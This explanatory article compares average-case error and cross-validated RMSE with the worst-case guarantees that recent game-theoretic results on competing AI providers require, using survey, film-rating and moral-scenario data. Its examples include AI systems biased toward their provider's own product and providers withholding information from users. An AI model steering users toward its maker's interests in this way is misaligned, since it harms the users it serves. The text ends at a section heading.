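# Average-case error and cross-validation as proxies for worst-case guarantees in learned approximations of preferences

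## What do average-case and worst-case error measure in a learned model of preferences?

A learned model of preferences is a function that researchers fit to people's ratings, choices or survey answers so it can predict how much a person or group would value an outcome nobody asked them about. Online shops use such models to recommend products, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. No fitted function matches the real preferences exactly. The average-case error is the typical size of the mismatch over some range of cases, and the worst-case error is the largest mismatch across all possible cases.

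Some theorems about AI assume a small worst-case error, but the accompanying experiments report average error. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can get good results from rival AI systems whose aims all differ from hers, provided that a weighted mix of their providers' utilities stays close to her own in every case. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users with different preferences. Both papers check this condition against data by measuring average error.

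### Utility functions and the data behind them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preference as a comparison between options. A person's comparisons across a whole set of options produce a preference ordering. A utility function represents this ordering by assigning higher numbers to the options the person prefers.

Different numbers can represent the same ordering. For example, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 rank three meals the same way as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Saying that a model is off by 0.05 therefore requires numbers whose differences are meaningful, and economists commonly get these from choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between a middling meal for certain and a coin toss between the best meal and the worst, the middling meal has a utility halfway between the other two. Such utilities are called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. People answer these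 questions inconsistently, so *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) adds a random error to each gamble's expected utility, then looks for the utility function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

The function u(a, y) gives the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, of taking action a when the world is in state y. Each pair of an action and a state is called a cell, such as leaving the umbrella at home on a stormy day. In a survey, we can treat each question as a state and each answer as an action, so giving answer B to question 14 is also a cell.

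Ratings are the most direct data on utilities. In their earlier study, Collina and colleagues used the average human rating of each film in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, as the user's utility for that film. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how reviewers combine scores on separate criteria, such as a hotel's cleanliness and location, into an overall score. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Their method fits such a function by least squares, with an adjustable penalty for departing from a plain weighted sum.

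People often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option y in context x a score r(x, y), and it sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

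σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. The fitting procedure picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the data determine only the differences between scores. AI developers call such a fitted score a reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it approximates human preferences, while the true reward is unobserved. When the choices come from many people, the score also depends on how the developers sampled and pooled them.

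Researchers must choose how to convert survey answers into utilities. In the later study, Collina and colleagues set a group's utility for an answer equal to the share of the group that chose it, so an answer that 62 percent picked would have utility 0.62. In the earlier study, they used individual respondents and gave the chosen answer a 1 and every other answer a 0, before adjusting for the number of options. In both studies, they approximated the utilities with a weighted sum of several language models' answer probabilities, with no negative weights.

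Whatever their source, the data cover only some of the possible combinations of scores. The Tripadvisor reviews that Kitch and Shah analyse rate hotels on six criteria with five possible scores each, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If a combination appears in no training review, their method assigns it the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that the observed combinations permit.

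In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes of a heart-transplant policy. These outcomes form a continuum and trade off objectives such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after surgery and equity. If all one knows about a utility function is that it never falls when an objective improves, even finding the best outcome for two such functions can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The researchers therefore assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, and about 40 questions per participant were enough. Because of this assumption, those answers also apply to all the outcomes that no participant saw.

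More data of the same kind would not necessarily fill the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the true preference probabilities if the model is correct, but their guarantee covers only pairs that the data-collection process compares.

### Residuals, and two ways to summarise them

Let û(a, y) be the learned approximation. Its residual at a cell is the approximation's value minus the true utility:

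e(a, y) = û(a, y) − u(a, y).

To get the root mean squared error, or RMSE, one first has to choose an evaluation distribution P, which gives each cell a probability P(a, y). Then one squares each residual, multiplies it by the probability of its cell, adds up the products and takes the square root:

RMSE = √( Σ P(a, y) · e(a, y)² ).

The worst-case error is the largest residual in absolute value over all cells:

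worst-case error = max |e(a, y)|.

Worst-case error does not depend on a distribution over the cells. Mathematicians also call it the sup-norm error, and they write "sup" (supremum) instead of "max" when the number of cells is infinite.

An invented example illustrates the difference. A person can take an umbrella or leave it at home in each of five kinds of weather, which gives ten cells.

| Action | Weather | True utility | Approximation | Residual | Squared residual |
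|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Sunny | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Take | Cloudy | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Take | Drizzle | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Take | Rain | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Take | Storm | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Leave | Sunny | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Leave | Cloudy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Leave | Drizzle | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
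| Leave | Rain | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Leave | Storm | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |

If P gives every cell probability 0.1, the mean squared error is (9 × 0.0004 + 0.16) / 10 = 0.01636, and its square root, the RMSE, is about 0.13. The worst-case error is 0.40, roughly three times as large. Some papers, including the earlier study by Collina and colleagues, report the mean squared error without taking the square root. On that scale the same model's error is about 0.016, which is not directly comparable to a utility.

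Ten residuals of 0.128 each would give the same RMSE and a worst-case error of 0.128, so RMSE alone does not distinguish the two models. RMSE can never exceed the worst-case error, because the average of the squared residuals cannot be larger than the largest squared residual.

The definition of a residual assumes that the true utility is known. When researchers define utility as a group's share of survey answers, they can calculate it from the data. They can't observe it directly in the hotel reviews. Kitch and Shah treat each overall rating as the reviewers' shared preference function plus noise, so the gap between a prediction and a rating includes both the model's error and that noise. For the 2019 Tripadvisor reviews, their method had a mean squared error of 0.217 on reviews it had not seen. They attribute all but 0.013 of this to noise, though they say this way of splitting the error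 tends to understate the model's share.

### Small on average and small everywhere

Whether the average error is small depends on both the model and the distribution P. Suppose the umbrella's owner lives where storms are rare, and P gives the bad cell a probability of 1 percent, with the other 99 percent spread evenly over the remaining nine. The RMSE drops to about 0.045. With a probability of one half on the bad cell it rises to 0.28, and with a probability of zero it is exactly 0.02. The worst-case error is 0.40 in all three cases because it depends only on the model.

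The choice of P depends on the purpose. Kitch and Shah use P to represent the typical combinations of scores that reviewers give, which is sensible for predicting the next review.

For any distribution Q over the cells, the averages of û and u under Q differ by no more than the worst-case error, because û and u differ by no more than that at any cell. A single bound ε on the worst-case error therefore covers every Q, which is useful for proving a theorem when Q isn't known in advance. This is the case in the game that Collina and colleagues study, where the AI providers choose how their systems converse, the user chooses how to respond, and these choices jointly determine which actions she takes in which states. Collina and colleagues note that one of their proofs needs the bound only for outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under the conversation rule that is best for the user. But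 identifying those outcomes generally requires solving the game first, so it is simpler to assume closeness at every cell.

A sample is much more informative about an average than about a maximum. Suppose an experimenter can check only five of the ten umbrella cells, picked at random. Half of all such samples miss the bad cell, and in those she finds a mean squared error of 0.0004 and a largest residual of 0.02. In the other half she finds 0.0323 and 0.40. The mean squared errors average 0.01636, the correct value for all ten cells, but the largest residuals average 0.21, about half the true worst-case error. The largest residual in a sample can fall below the worst-case error but never exceed it, so its average is too low whenever some samples miss the worst cell. With thousands of cells and one bad one, most small samples would miss it.

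### How five-fold cross-validation works

A model usually fits the data it was trained on better than other data. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that only repeats the labels it has seen, which gets a perfect score on those labels but predicts nothing useful about new data. The remedy is to hold some data out of training and test the model on them. Cross-validation repeats this with a different portion held out each time, until all the data have been used for testing.

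For example, five-fold cross-validation on a 100-question survey can test a model that approximates a group's utilities by a weighted sum of several AI systems' utilities plus a constant.

1. Shuffle the questions and deal them into five parts of 20, called folds.
2. Set the first fold aside. On the other 80 questions, find the non-negative weights and the constant that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible.
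3. Apply those weights to the 20 questions in the first fold, and compute the residual for each answer.
4. Do the same with the second fold set aside, then the third, the fourth and the fifth, with a fresh fit each time.
5. Average the errors from the five rounds.

Five-fold cross-validation uses each question four times for fitting and once for testing. This produces five slightly different sets of weights, and the final figure describes all five together.

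In their later study, Collina and colleagues split the data by question, as in the steps above, rather than by individual cell. This makes the test harder because the shares of a group that pick each answer to a question add up to one. With a split by cell, a model given the shares for all but one answer could work out the last by subtraction.

Suppose each kind of weather in the umbrella table is a fold of two cells, and the table's residuals come from five rounds that each predict the weather they left out. The mean squared error is 0.0004 for sunny, cloudy, drizzle and rain, and (0.0004 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.0802 for storm. The average over the folds is 0.01636, and its square root is 0.128, as before. Taking the square root within each fold first gives 0.02 four times and 0.283 once, and those five numbers average 0.073. scikit-learn describes the reported score as the average of the values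 from the separate rounds, so the result depends on whether each round is scored by squared error or its root. People may call either 0.128 or 0.073 the cross-validated RMSE, though both come from the same ten residuals.

Researchers also use held-out data to choose between versions of a model. Kitch and Shah fit their function with a range of penalties on three quarters of the training data, keep the penalty that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refit on all of the training data. They note that K-fold cross-validation would work equally well instead of a single split. Because they use the training data to select the penalty, they set aside a further 20 percent of the Tripadvisor reviews and compute their reported errors on those.

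## Which guarantee needs a worst-case bound, and what did its authors measure instead?

A drug company might offer doctors an AI diagnostic system that usually recommends the best treatment but favors the company's own products. Collina and colleagues posted their earlier study of competition between such providers in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026, the month the later study appeared.

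### The game and the market alignment condition

In the earlier study, a user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. She has some information about it, and the providers' systems have more. The game runs in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will reply at every point in a conversation. A language model that a company has trained and released is a rule of this kind.
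2. The user learns all the rules and decides how she will converse with the systems.
3. She talks with them, forms a view about the state, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.
4. Her action and the true state determine her own utility and the utility of every provider.

The rules form a Nash equilibrium if no provider can gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. Collina and colleagues compare the user's utility in equilibrium with a benchmark V*, the utility she would get from a single provider with the same utility function as hers.

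Their guarantees depend on the market alignment condition. Let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's utility when the user takes action a in state y. The condition holds if there are non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every action a and every state y.

The weighted sum plus the constant is the approximation û, so the expression between the bars is a residual. The condition therefore limits the worst-case error to ε. The best achievable worst-case error, ε*, is the smallest ε that any allowed weights and constant can meet.

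The drug company example shows how the condition can hold when no provider is aligned. In a simplified version with invented numbers, companies A and B each make one drug, and each offers an AI system to the same doctor. Half of her patients do better on drug A and the other half on drug B. Each company's utility equals the doctor's, plus 0.2 if she prescribes its own drug and minus 0.2 if she prescribes its rival's.

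| Patient | Prescription | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does better on A | Drug A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Does better on A | Drug B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Does better on B | Drug A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Does better on B | Drug B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each company prefers its own drug for every patient, but their biases cancel, so weighting the two companies' utilities by one half each reproduces the doctor's utility exactly (ε = 0).

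The condition can also arise from honest mistakes. Suppose every provider tries to copy the user's utility function and misses at random, with independent errors that average out to zero at each cell. Collina and colleagues prove that the plain average of k providers is then within ε of the user's utility at all N cells, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

k > ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For a survey of 100 questions with four answers each, N is 400. Achieving an ε of 0.05 with 95 percent probability then requires 1,937 providers, and an ε of 0.1 requires 485. Ten times as many cells would add only about 460 providers to the 1,937, because the required number grows with the logarithm of N. Real providers train their systems on much of the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

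### Where the loss of 2ε comes from

The proof is easiest to follow for what Collina and colleagues call the best-AI selection game. The user evaluates all the systems, then uses only the one that offers her the highest expected utility. The providers she doesn't choose still care about what she does. By the theorem, if the market alignment condition holds with error ε, her expected utility is at least V* − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium.

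1. Suppose, for contradiction, that in some equilibrium she gets less than V* − 2ε.
2. Let any one provider switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. This rule gives her V*, which is more than anything else on offer, so she selects it. The outcome is the same whichever provider switches.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. So for each provider i, E_switch[Uᵢ] ≤ E_eq[Uᵢ], where E_switch is the average over the actions and states that follow the switch, and E_eq is the average over those in equilibrium.
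4. Multiply each of these inequalities by wᵢ and add them up. The weights are not negative, so the direction is preserved: E_switch[Σ wᵢUᵢ] ≤ E_eq[Σ wᵢUᵢ].
5. Apply the market alignment condition to the left side. The weighted sum is at least u − c − ε at every cell, so the left side is at least V* − c − ε.
6. Apply the condition to the right side. The weighted sum is at most u − c + ε at every cell, so the right side is at most E_eq[u] − c + ε.
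7. Put the two together: V* − c − ε ≤ E_eq[u] − c + ε. The constant c cancels, which leaves E_eq[u] ≥ V* − 2ε and contradicts step 1.

The weighted sum can undervalue the outcome after the switch by up to ε and overvalue the equilibrium outcome by up to ε, for a combined error of up to 2ε. The two errors arise under different distributions over cells, and a bound that holds at every cell covers both.

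Suppose the doctor uses company A's system, which recommends drug A for everyone, and company B's system is no more helpful. Her expected utility is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, while an honest system would give her (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. If company B switches to an honest system, she selects it and company B's expected utility rises from 0.45 to 0.75, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. Company A would not switch, because honesty would lower its utility from 0.85 to 0.75. The average of the two companies' changes, +0.30 and −0.10, is +0.10, which equals the doctor's gain. Whenever she would gain from honesty, at least one company would too. If the condition holds only with error ε, the average change can fall short of her gain by as much as 2ε, and a loss of that size can persist.

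Collina and colleagues prove two more theorems, for a user who talks with all the systems before each decision. In the first, she again loses at most 2ε if a perfectly aligned provider could lead her to the best action. In the second, an aligned provider need only teach her roughly how good each action is, but she has to report her beliefs honestly during the conversation and choose by quantal response, taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility). Her loss is then at most 2ε, plus a term for the errors in her estimates, plus ln(number of actions)/λ. With four actions and λ = 50, the last term is about 0.03.

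The condition alone does not help the user if the providers ignore each other. In one example, the utilities of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer add up to the judge's. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further information. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge averages 5/3, although she would get 2 with full information.

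### Several users with different preferences

In the later study, Collina and colleagues let each provider's utility depend on the actions of n users. They compare a personalised version of the game, in which a provider can give each user a different conversation rule, with an anonymous version, in which it has to use one rule for everybody. Providers may also have different information, so each user's benchmark becomes what she could get from a perfectly aligned provider that uses only the information the relevant providers have in common.

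They call their first condition weak market alignment, and it has two parts:

- Each provider j's utility is a sum of separate terms for the users, λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y), plus a constant, to within an error ε_P. Fⱼᵢ measures how much provider j likes user i's action, and λⱼᵢ measures how much weight it places on her.
- Each user's utility is within ε_U of a non-negative weighted sum of the terms Fⱼᵢ, plus a constant, for every action and state.

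Under this condition, every user in the personalised game loses at most 2ε_U + 2ε_Pμᵢ relative to her benchmark in every equilibrium. Here μᵢ is a sum over the providers that count towards her approximation, and each contributes its weight in that approximation divided by the weight it places on her. If ε_P is zero, the maximum loss is 2ε_U, which matches the 2ε in the earlier study. The proof is also similar, because a provider can improve its rule for one user without changing anything for the rest.

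Without personalisation, weak market alignment does not guarantee users good utility. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users who have identical preferences and information. Each provider wants one user to learn the truth but cares more about keeping the other from learning it. Since both users see the same rule, both providers reveal nothing. In such an equilibrium, the users' utility can be arbitrarily close to zero, even when an aligned provider would give them a utility of 1.

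The anonymous game therefore calls for strong market alignment, which turns the approximation around. Each provider's utility now has to be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities:

| Uⱼ(a₁, …, aₙ, y) − (λⱼ₁u₁(a₁, y) + … + λⱼₙuₙ(aₙ, y) + cⱼ) | ≤ ε for every combination of actions and every state.

Suppose also that each provider has a rule that is best for all users at once, such as revealing everything it knows. Then every user i gets at least her benchmark minus 2ε/λᵢ*, where λᵢ* is the largest weight any provider places on her. The number 1/λᵢ* is her transfer factor.

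The division by λᵢ* comes from the provider's incentives. If the provider with the largest weight on user i switches to the best rule and this raises the user's utility by g, the weighted sum of users' utilities rises by at least λᵢ* × g, because no other user loses. The provider's own utility can differ from this sum by up to ε before the switch and up to ε after it, so the provider is sure to gain only if λᵢ* × g is greater than 2ε. An equilibrium can therefore leave the user's utility as much as 2ε/λᵢ* below what the best rule would give.

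This can make a small error weaken the guarantee substantially. With ε = 0.05 and a transfer factor of 7, the slack is 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7. On a utility scale of 0 to 1, a user with a benchmark of 0.9 is then guaranteed only 0.2. In the personalised game, with ε_U = 0.05 and ε_P = 0, she would be guaranteed 0.8. Once the transfer factor reaches 10, an ε of 0.05 gives a slack of at least 1, so no user is guaranteed any utility.

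In both versions of the game, the condition has to hold only for some subset of the providers, and the others may have any utilities. If a new user arrives whose preferences do not fit the condition, the existing users keep their guarantees in the personalised game but can lose them in the anonymous game. Collina and colleagues give an example of such a loss, in which an existing user's utility falls from 1 to at most 2/3.

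### What the earlier study measured

To test the market alignment condition, Collina and colleagues took 1,000 moral scenarios from ETHICS, a public collection, and had the language model GPT-4.1 mini score each one from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right" in the role of an everyday person with common sense. They used these scores as the user's utilities. Another model then reworded the instructions in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini's scores under each version became the utilities of one provider. For MovieLens, they used average ratings as the user's utilities, kept only films with at least 20 ratings, and again made 100 providers from versions of one prompt.

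They fitted the weights by non-negative least squares, the method in the cross-validation example above. The proof also requires non-negative weights, since a negative weight would reverse that provider's inequality in step 4. But least squares minimises the average squared residual, while the theorem concerns the largest residual.

The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to compare the fitted mixture with the best single provider. With all 100 providers, the mixture's mean squared error was about 52 percent lower on ETHICS and about 75 percent lower on MovieLens, equivalent to reductions in RMSE of roughly 31 and 50 percent. When the weights also had to sum to 1, as in the formal definition, the reductions in mean squared error were about 52 and 71 percent. A plain average of all the providers did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single provider. The fitted mixture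 gave nonzero weight to about 18 of the 100 providers on ETHICS and about 26 on MovieLens.

The ETHICS test is favourable because the same model simulated both the user and the providers, and the prompts differed only in wording. Collina and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the providers had different outlooks. They wrote six base prompts for ETHICS, describing people such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and six for MovieLens, each describing a fan of a different genre. They reworded these to make 100 providers for each data set and again found that the mixture had much lower error than the best single provider.

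They also used real survey answers from a data set called OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built from 15 Pew Research Center surveys for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answers from thousands of Americans and from nine language models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The researchers gave each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one. The models are now several generations old. One of the newest, text-davinci-003, often put nearly all its probability on a single answer, such as more than 99 percent on approval of President Biden.

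For each survey panel, Collina and colleagues drew 50 respondents at random and tried to approximate each person's answers with every subset of the nine models. They report four panels in detail. The non-negative mixture consistently had a lower mean squared error than the best single model, and its error generally fell as they added models. They take these results as support for the market alignment condition.

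In the earlier study, the researchers also tested the theorem itself by simulating the best-AI selection game with three small tables of utilities. In these simulations, the user has no information of her own and each provider sends her one message. Two of the tables are invented and have 9 and 12 cells. The third has 18 cells and comes from MovieLens. Its states are six genres, its actions are the three most-rated films in each, and the providers are groups of fans who give their favourite genre high ratings. Every group of fans rates all of these films at or above the general average, and the constant c can partly absorb that difference.

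A conversation rule here is a list that assigns a recommendation to each state, and the smallest table allows only 27 such lists. The researchers looked for equilibria in two ways. They let providers take turns offering the user a better rule whenever it also benefited the provider, until no provider wanted to change. They also searched the possible equilibria for the one worst for the user. For each set of providers, they computed ε as a maximum, but only over outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under the user's best actions.

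The user's utility never fell below the best possible utility minus 2ε. In some cases it equaled this bound with ε above zero, so the theorem's 2ε cannot be reduced in general. Usually her utility was higher than the bound. Adding a second provider raised it substantially in most cases. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Collina and colleagues add that competition does not always help when the condition fails.

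### What the later study measured

In the later study, Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA again, but with demographic groups as the users. They chose two of its survey waves, W29 and W82. According to Santurkar and colleagues, W29 asked 4,867 people 77 questions about gender in September 2017. W82 asked 2,596 people 104 questions about global attitudes in February 2021. Collina and colleagues grouped the respondents by nine attributes, including political ideology, religion, income and age.

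A provider's utility is the average, over the groups, of the probability that its model assigns to the answer each group picks. This is already a sum of separate terms for the users, so ε_P is exactly zero and only ε_U has to be estimated. The researchers fitted each group's utilities, which are its answer shares, by non-negative least squares with a constant, and measured the RMSE on held-out questions. The RMSE fell as they added models, though by less each time. The fitted mixture generally did better than both the best single model and an equal-weight average, although for race and sex in the 2021 wave the equal-weight average came close once there were enough models.

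The hardest group to approximate in each partition had an RMSE 5 to 20 percent above the partition's mean. People who describe themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest of the five ideological groups. Among religious groups, Protestants were hardest in 2017 and agnostics in 2021. Collina and colleagues note that these hardest groups would dominate the worst-case bound.

Strong market alignment concerns combinations of actions, so here a cell is a question together with one answer for every group. The researchers sampled these combinations by drawing each group's answer at random according to that group's shares, so popular answers came up more often than rare ones. They then fitted each provider's utility as a non-negative weighted sum of the groups' utilities. The error was about 30 to 40 percent larger than for weak market alignment with a similar number of models. The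 two fits predict different quantities, so this comparison is rough.

The transfer factors varied far more than the errors. The table gives the factor for the worst-off group when only one model is available, and the last column shows the resulting slack if ε were 0.05.

| Available model | Worst-off group's transfer factor | Slack if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, political ideology | about 7 | 0.7 |
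| Best single model, religion | about 20 to 30 | 2 to 3 |
| Worst single model, political ideology | over 10,000 | over 1,000 |

The extreme values arise when a provider's fitted weight on some group is close to zero. Adding one or two models usually reduced the factor by orders of magnitude, because the factor depends only on the provider with the largest weight on that group. For religion, which has more groups, the factor took four or five models to stabilize.

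Some of the transfer factor comes from how Collina and colleagues defined a provider's utility. With five groups, a provider whose probabilities exactly matched every group's shares would fit with a weight of 1/5 on each, giving a transfer factor of 5. The factor also grows with the number of groups. When they went from two groups to five, the fitting error fell but the worst transfer factor rose faster, so the overall bound loosened.

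They repeated the analysis with two other ways of turning a model's probabilities into utilities, the logarithmic and Brier scores, which statisticians use to grade forecasts. The patterns were the same, although the logarithmic score gave higher transfer factors.

### The stated case for using RMSE

In the earlier study, Collina and colleagues use the name "alignment error" both for ε in the market alignment condition and for the mean squared error in their experiments. In the later one, Collina and colleagues distinguish the two quantities and explain the substitution in a short passage on measurement. They acknowledge that their theorems rely on worst-case bounds over all action profiles, meaning all combinations of the users' actions, and all states. They then make three claims:

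- **Computation.** Calculating the worst-case errors exactly is prohibitive. They therefore use RMSE and transfer factors, estimated by five-fold cross-validation over questions, as tractable proxies.
- **Necessity.** The average-case RMSE is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A small RMSE is thus "necessary but not sufficient" for the conditions to hold at the level the RMSE suggests. By this reasoning, an RMSE of 0.08 would rule out an ε of 0.05, but it would not establish an ε of 0.08.
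- **Small spaces.** RMSE can still be a good proxy when the action and state spaces are modest in size, and they consider the spaces in their own experiments to be modest.

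## What does cross-validated error estimate, and is a small value necessary for the guarantee?

For some kinds of RMSE, a small value is necessary for the market alignment condition. Collina and colleagues, however, report cross-validated RMSE, computed from survey shares that contain sampling noise. Cross-validation and noise both tend to raise it, so a market that satisfies the condition can appear to fail it.

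### Why RMSE cannot exceed the worst-case error

Take one fixed approximation û, and let M be its worst-case error. At every cell the squared residual is at most M². Multiplying by the cell's probability and adding up over all cells gives

Σ P(a, y) · e(a, y)² ≤ M² · Σ P(a, y) = M²,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Taking square roots gives RMSE ≤ M. The two are equal only if every cell that P can draw has a residual of exactly M or −M.

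The inequality holds for any distribution P, provided both sides refer to the same approximation, utilities and set of cells. The market alignment condition isn't tied to one particular approximation, so the relevant worst-case error is ε*, the smallest achievable with any allowed weights. If a fitted mixture has an RMSE of 0.08, its worst-case error is at least 0.08, but a mixture with other weights might stay within 0.05 everywhere. To rule out an ε of 0.05, a researcher has to show that no allowed weights can achieve it.

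### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Least squares helps because it finds the weights with the smallest RMSE. Whether that RMSE is a lower bound on ε* depends on which cells the researcher uses for fitting and which for testing.

| Quantity | How the weights are chosen | Where the error is measured | Can it exceed ε* if utilities are exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population RMSE | Smallest RMSE over all cells, under P | All cells, under P | No |
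| In-sample RMSE | Smallest RMSE over the sampled cells | The same sampled cells | No |
| Cross-validated RMSE | Smallest RMSE over four folds, five times | The fold left out each time | Yes |
| ε* | Smallest worst-case error (the minimax fit) | The single worst cell | – |

The same argument covers the first two rows. Under the minimax weights, no residual is larger than ε*, so by the inequality above, their RMSE is at most ε* over all cells and over any sample. Least squares minimizes RMSE on the cells it is fitted to, so its RMSE on those cells is also at most ε*.

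The argument requires the least-squares search to include the minimax weights. Dropping the formal requirement that the weights add up to 1 enlarges the search, so the RMSE is still a valid lower bound. A fit that leaves out some of the market's providers might miss the minimax weights.

Cross-validation tests weights on cells that were not used to choose them, so the cross-validated RMSE can exceed ε*. Suppose a user's utilities at four equally likely cells are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the only provider has the same utility everywhere, so fitting means choosing one constant. The best constant is 0.5, which is off by 0.1 at each cell. The population RMSE, the in-sample RMSE and ε* are therefore all 0.1. In leave-one-out cross-validation, when one of the 0.4s is left out, the other three cells average 0.533, which is off by 0.133 at the left-out cell. Leaving out any other cell gives an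 error of the same size, so the cross-validated RMSE is 0.133. Anyone who took this as a lower bound on ε* would wrongly conclude that no constant stays within 0.1 of the user's utility at every cell.

On average across possible samples of questions, the population mean squared error lies between the in-sample and cross-validated errors. The in-sample error is lower because least squares fits the weights to the sample, and the cross-validated error is higher because the weights from each round are only estimates of the best ones. A researcher who reports both the in-sample and the cross-validated RMSE therefore brackets the population RMSE, apart from sampling error, if the squared errors are averaged before taking the root.

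The gap depends on how many numbers the researcher has to fit. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed inputs, a formula that Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) quote in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* implies that fitting p numbers to n observations multiplies the expected squared error on new data by

(n − 1) / (n − p − 1),

compared with the best weights. The nine language models in OpinionQA and a constant make p = 10. The 2017 survey wave has 77 questions, and about 62 of them remain when one fold is left out. If we count each question as one observation, the factor is 61/51, or about 1.2, which raises the RMSE by 9 percent. The true excess is probably smaller, because each question supplies several cells and the ban on negative weights usually sets some weights to zero.

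There is no such gap if the theorem's states are only the survey questions. A fit to all of them is then a population fit, and its in-sample RMSE is a valid lower bound on ε*. Cross-validation becomes useful when the survey questions represent a larger set of possible questions.

### Sampling noise in survey shares

So far the utilities have been exact. In the later market study they are survey shares, and if the user is the whole demographic group, and not just its members who took the survey, each share is only an estimate. With r randomly chosen respondents and a true share u, its standard error is

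√( u(1 − u) / r ).

A group that made up just under 11 percent of the 2,596 people in the 2021 wave would have 280 respondents. If the true share is one half, the standard error is √(0.25/280), or about 0.03.

Let η be the sampling error, so that the measured share is u + η and the measured residual is e − η. On held-out questions, η is roughly independent of the fitted approximation. Squaring and averaging then gives

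measured RMSE² ≈ true RMSE² + average variance of η.

With a noise level of 0.03, the effect is large for good approximations and small for poor ones:

| True RMSE | Measured RMSE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.02 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.104 |

Even if a mixture of providers matches the group perfectly and ε* is zero, the researcher measures an RMSE of about 0.03. This error is somewhat lower for lopsided questions, such as about 0.02 for a question with four answers and true shares of 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent. The in-sample RMSE is also no longer a strict lower bound, because least squares can remove only part of the noise.

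Noise makes small groups look harder to satisfy. Suppose two groups, one with 280 respondents and the other with 1,000, both have a true RMSE of 0.05. For evenly split questions, their measured RMSEs would be about 0.058 and 0.052, a difference of 11 percent. Group size could therefore explain some of the 5 to 20 percent gap between the hardest groups and the average in the later study.

Researchers can estimate the noise and subtract it. They can estimate the noise variance of each measured share s as s(1 − s)/(r − 1) and average over the cells. They can also split the respondents at random into two halves and compute the shares in each. A quarter of the mean squared difference between the halves estimates the noise variance of the full-sample shares.

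Suppose nine models and a constant give a cross-validated RMSE of 0.060 on the 2017 wave for a group of 280 people. The mean squared error is 0.0036. Dividing by 1.2 to allow for the estimated weights leaves 0.0030, and subtracting 0.0009 for the noise leaves 0.0021, which gives a corrected RMSE of 0.046. A market with an ε* of 0.05 could therefore produce this result, even though the uncorrected RMSE is higher than 0.05. The same corrections reduce an RMSE of 0.080 to about 0.067, which still counts against an ε of 0.05.

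Noise can also hide real differences between models. On the Tripadvisor reviews, Kitch and Shah compared their method with least squares restricted to non-negative weights. Their method cut the part of the error they attribute to the model by up to 69 percent, but the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. The two methods would have looked much more alike if compared on total prediction error.

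### Which model the cross-validated error describes

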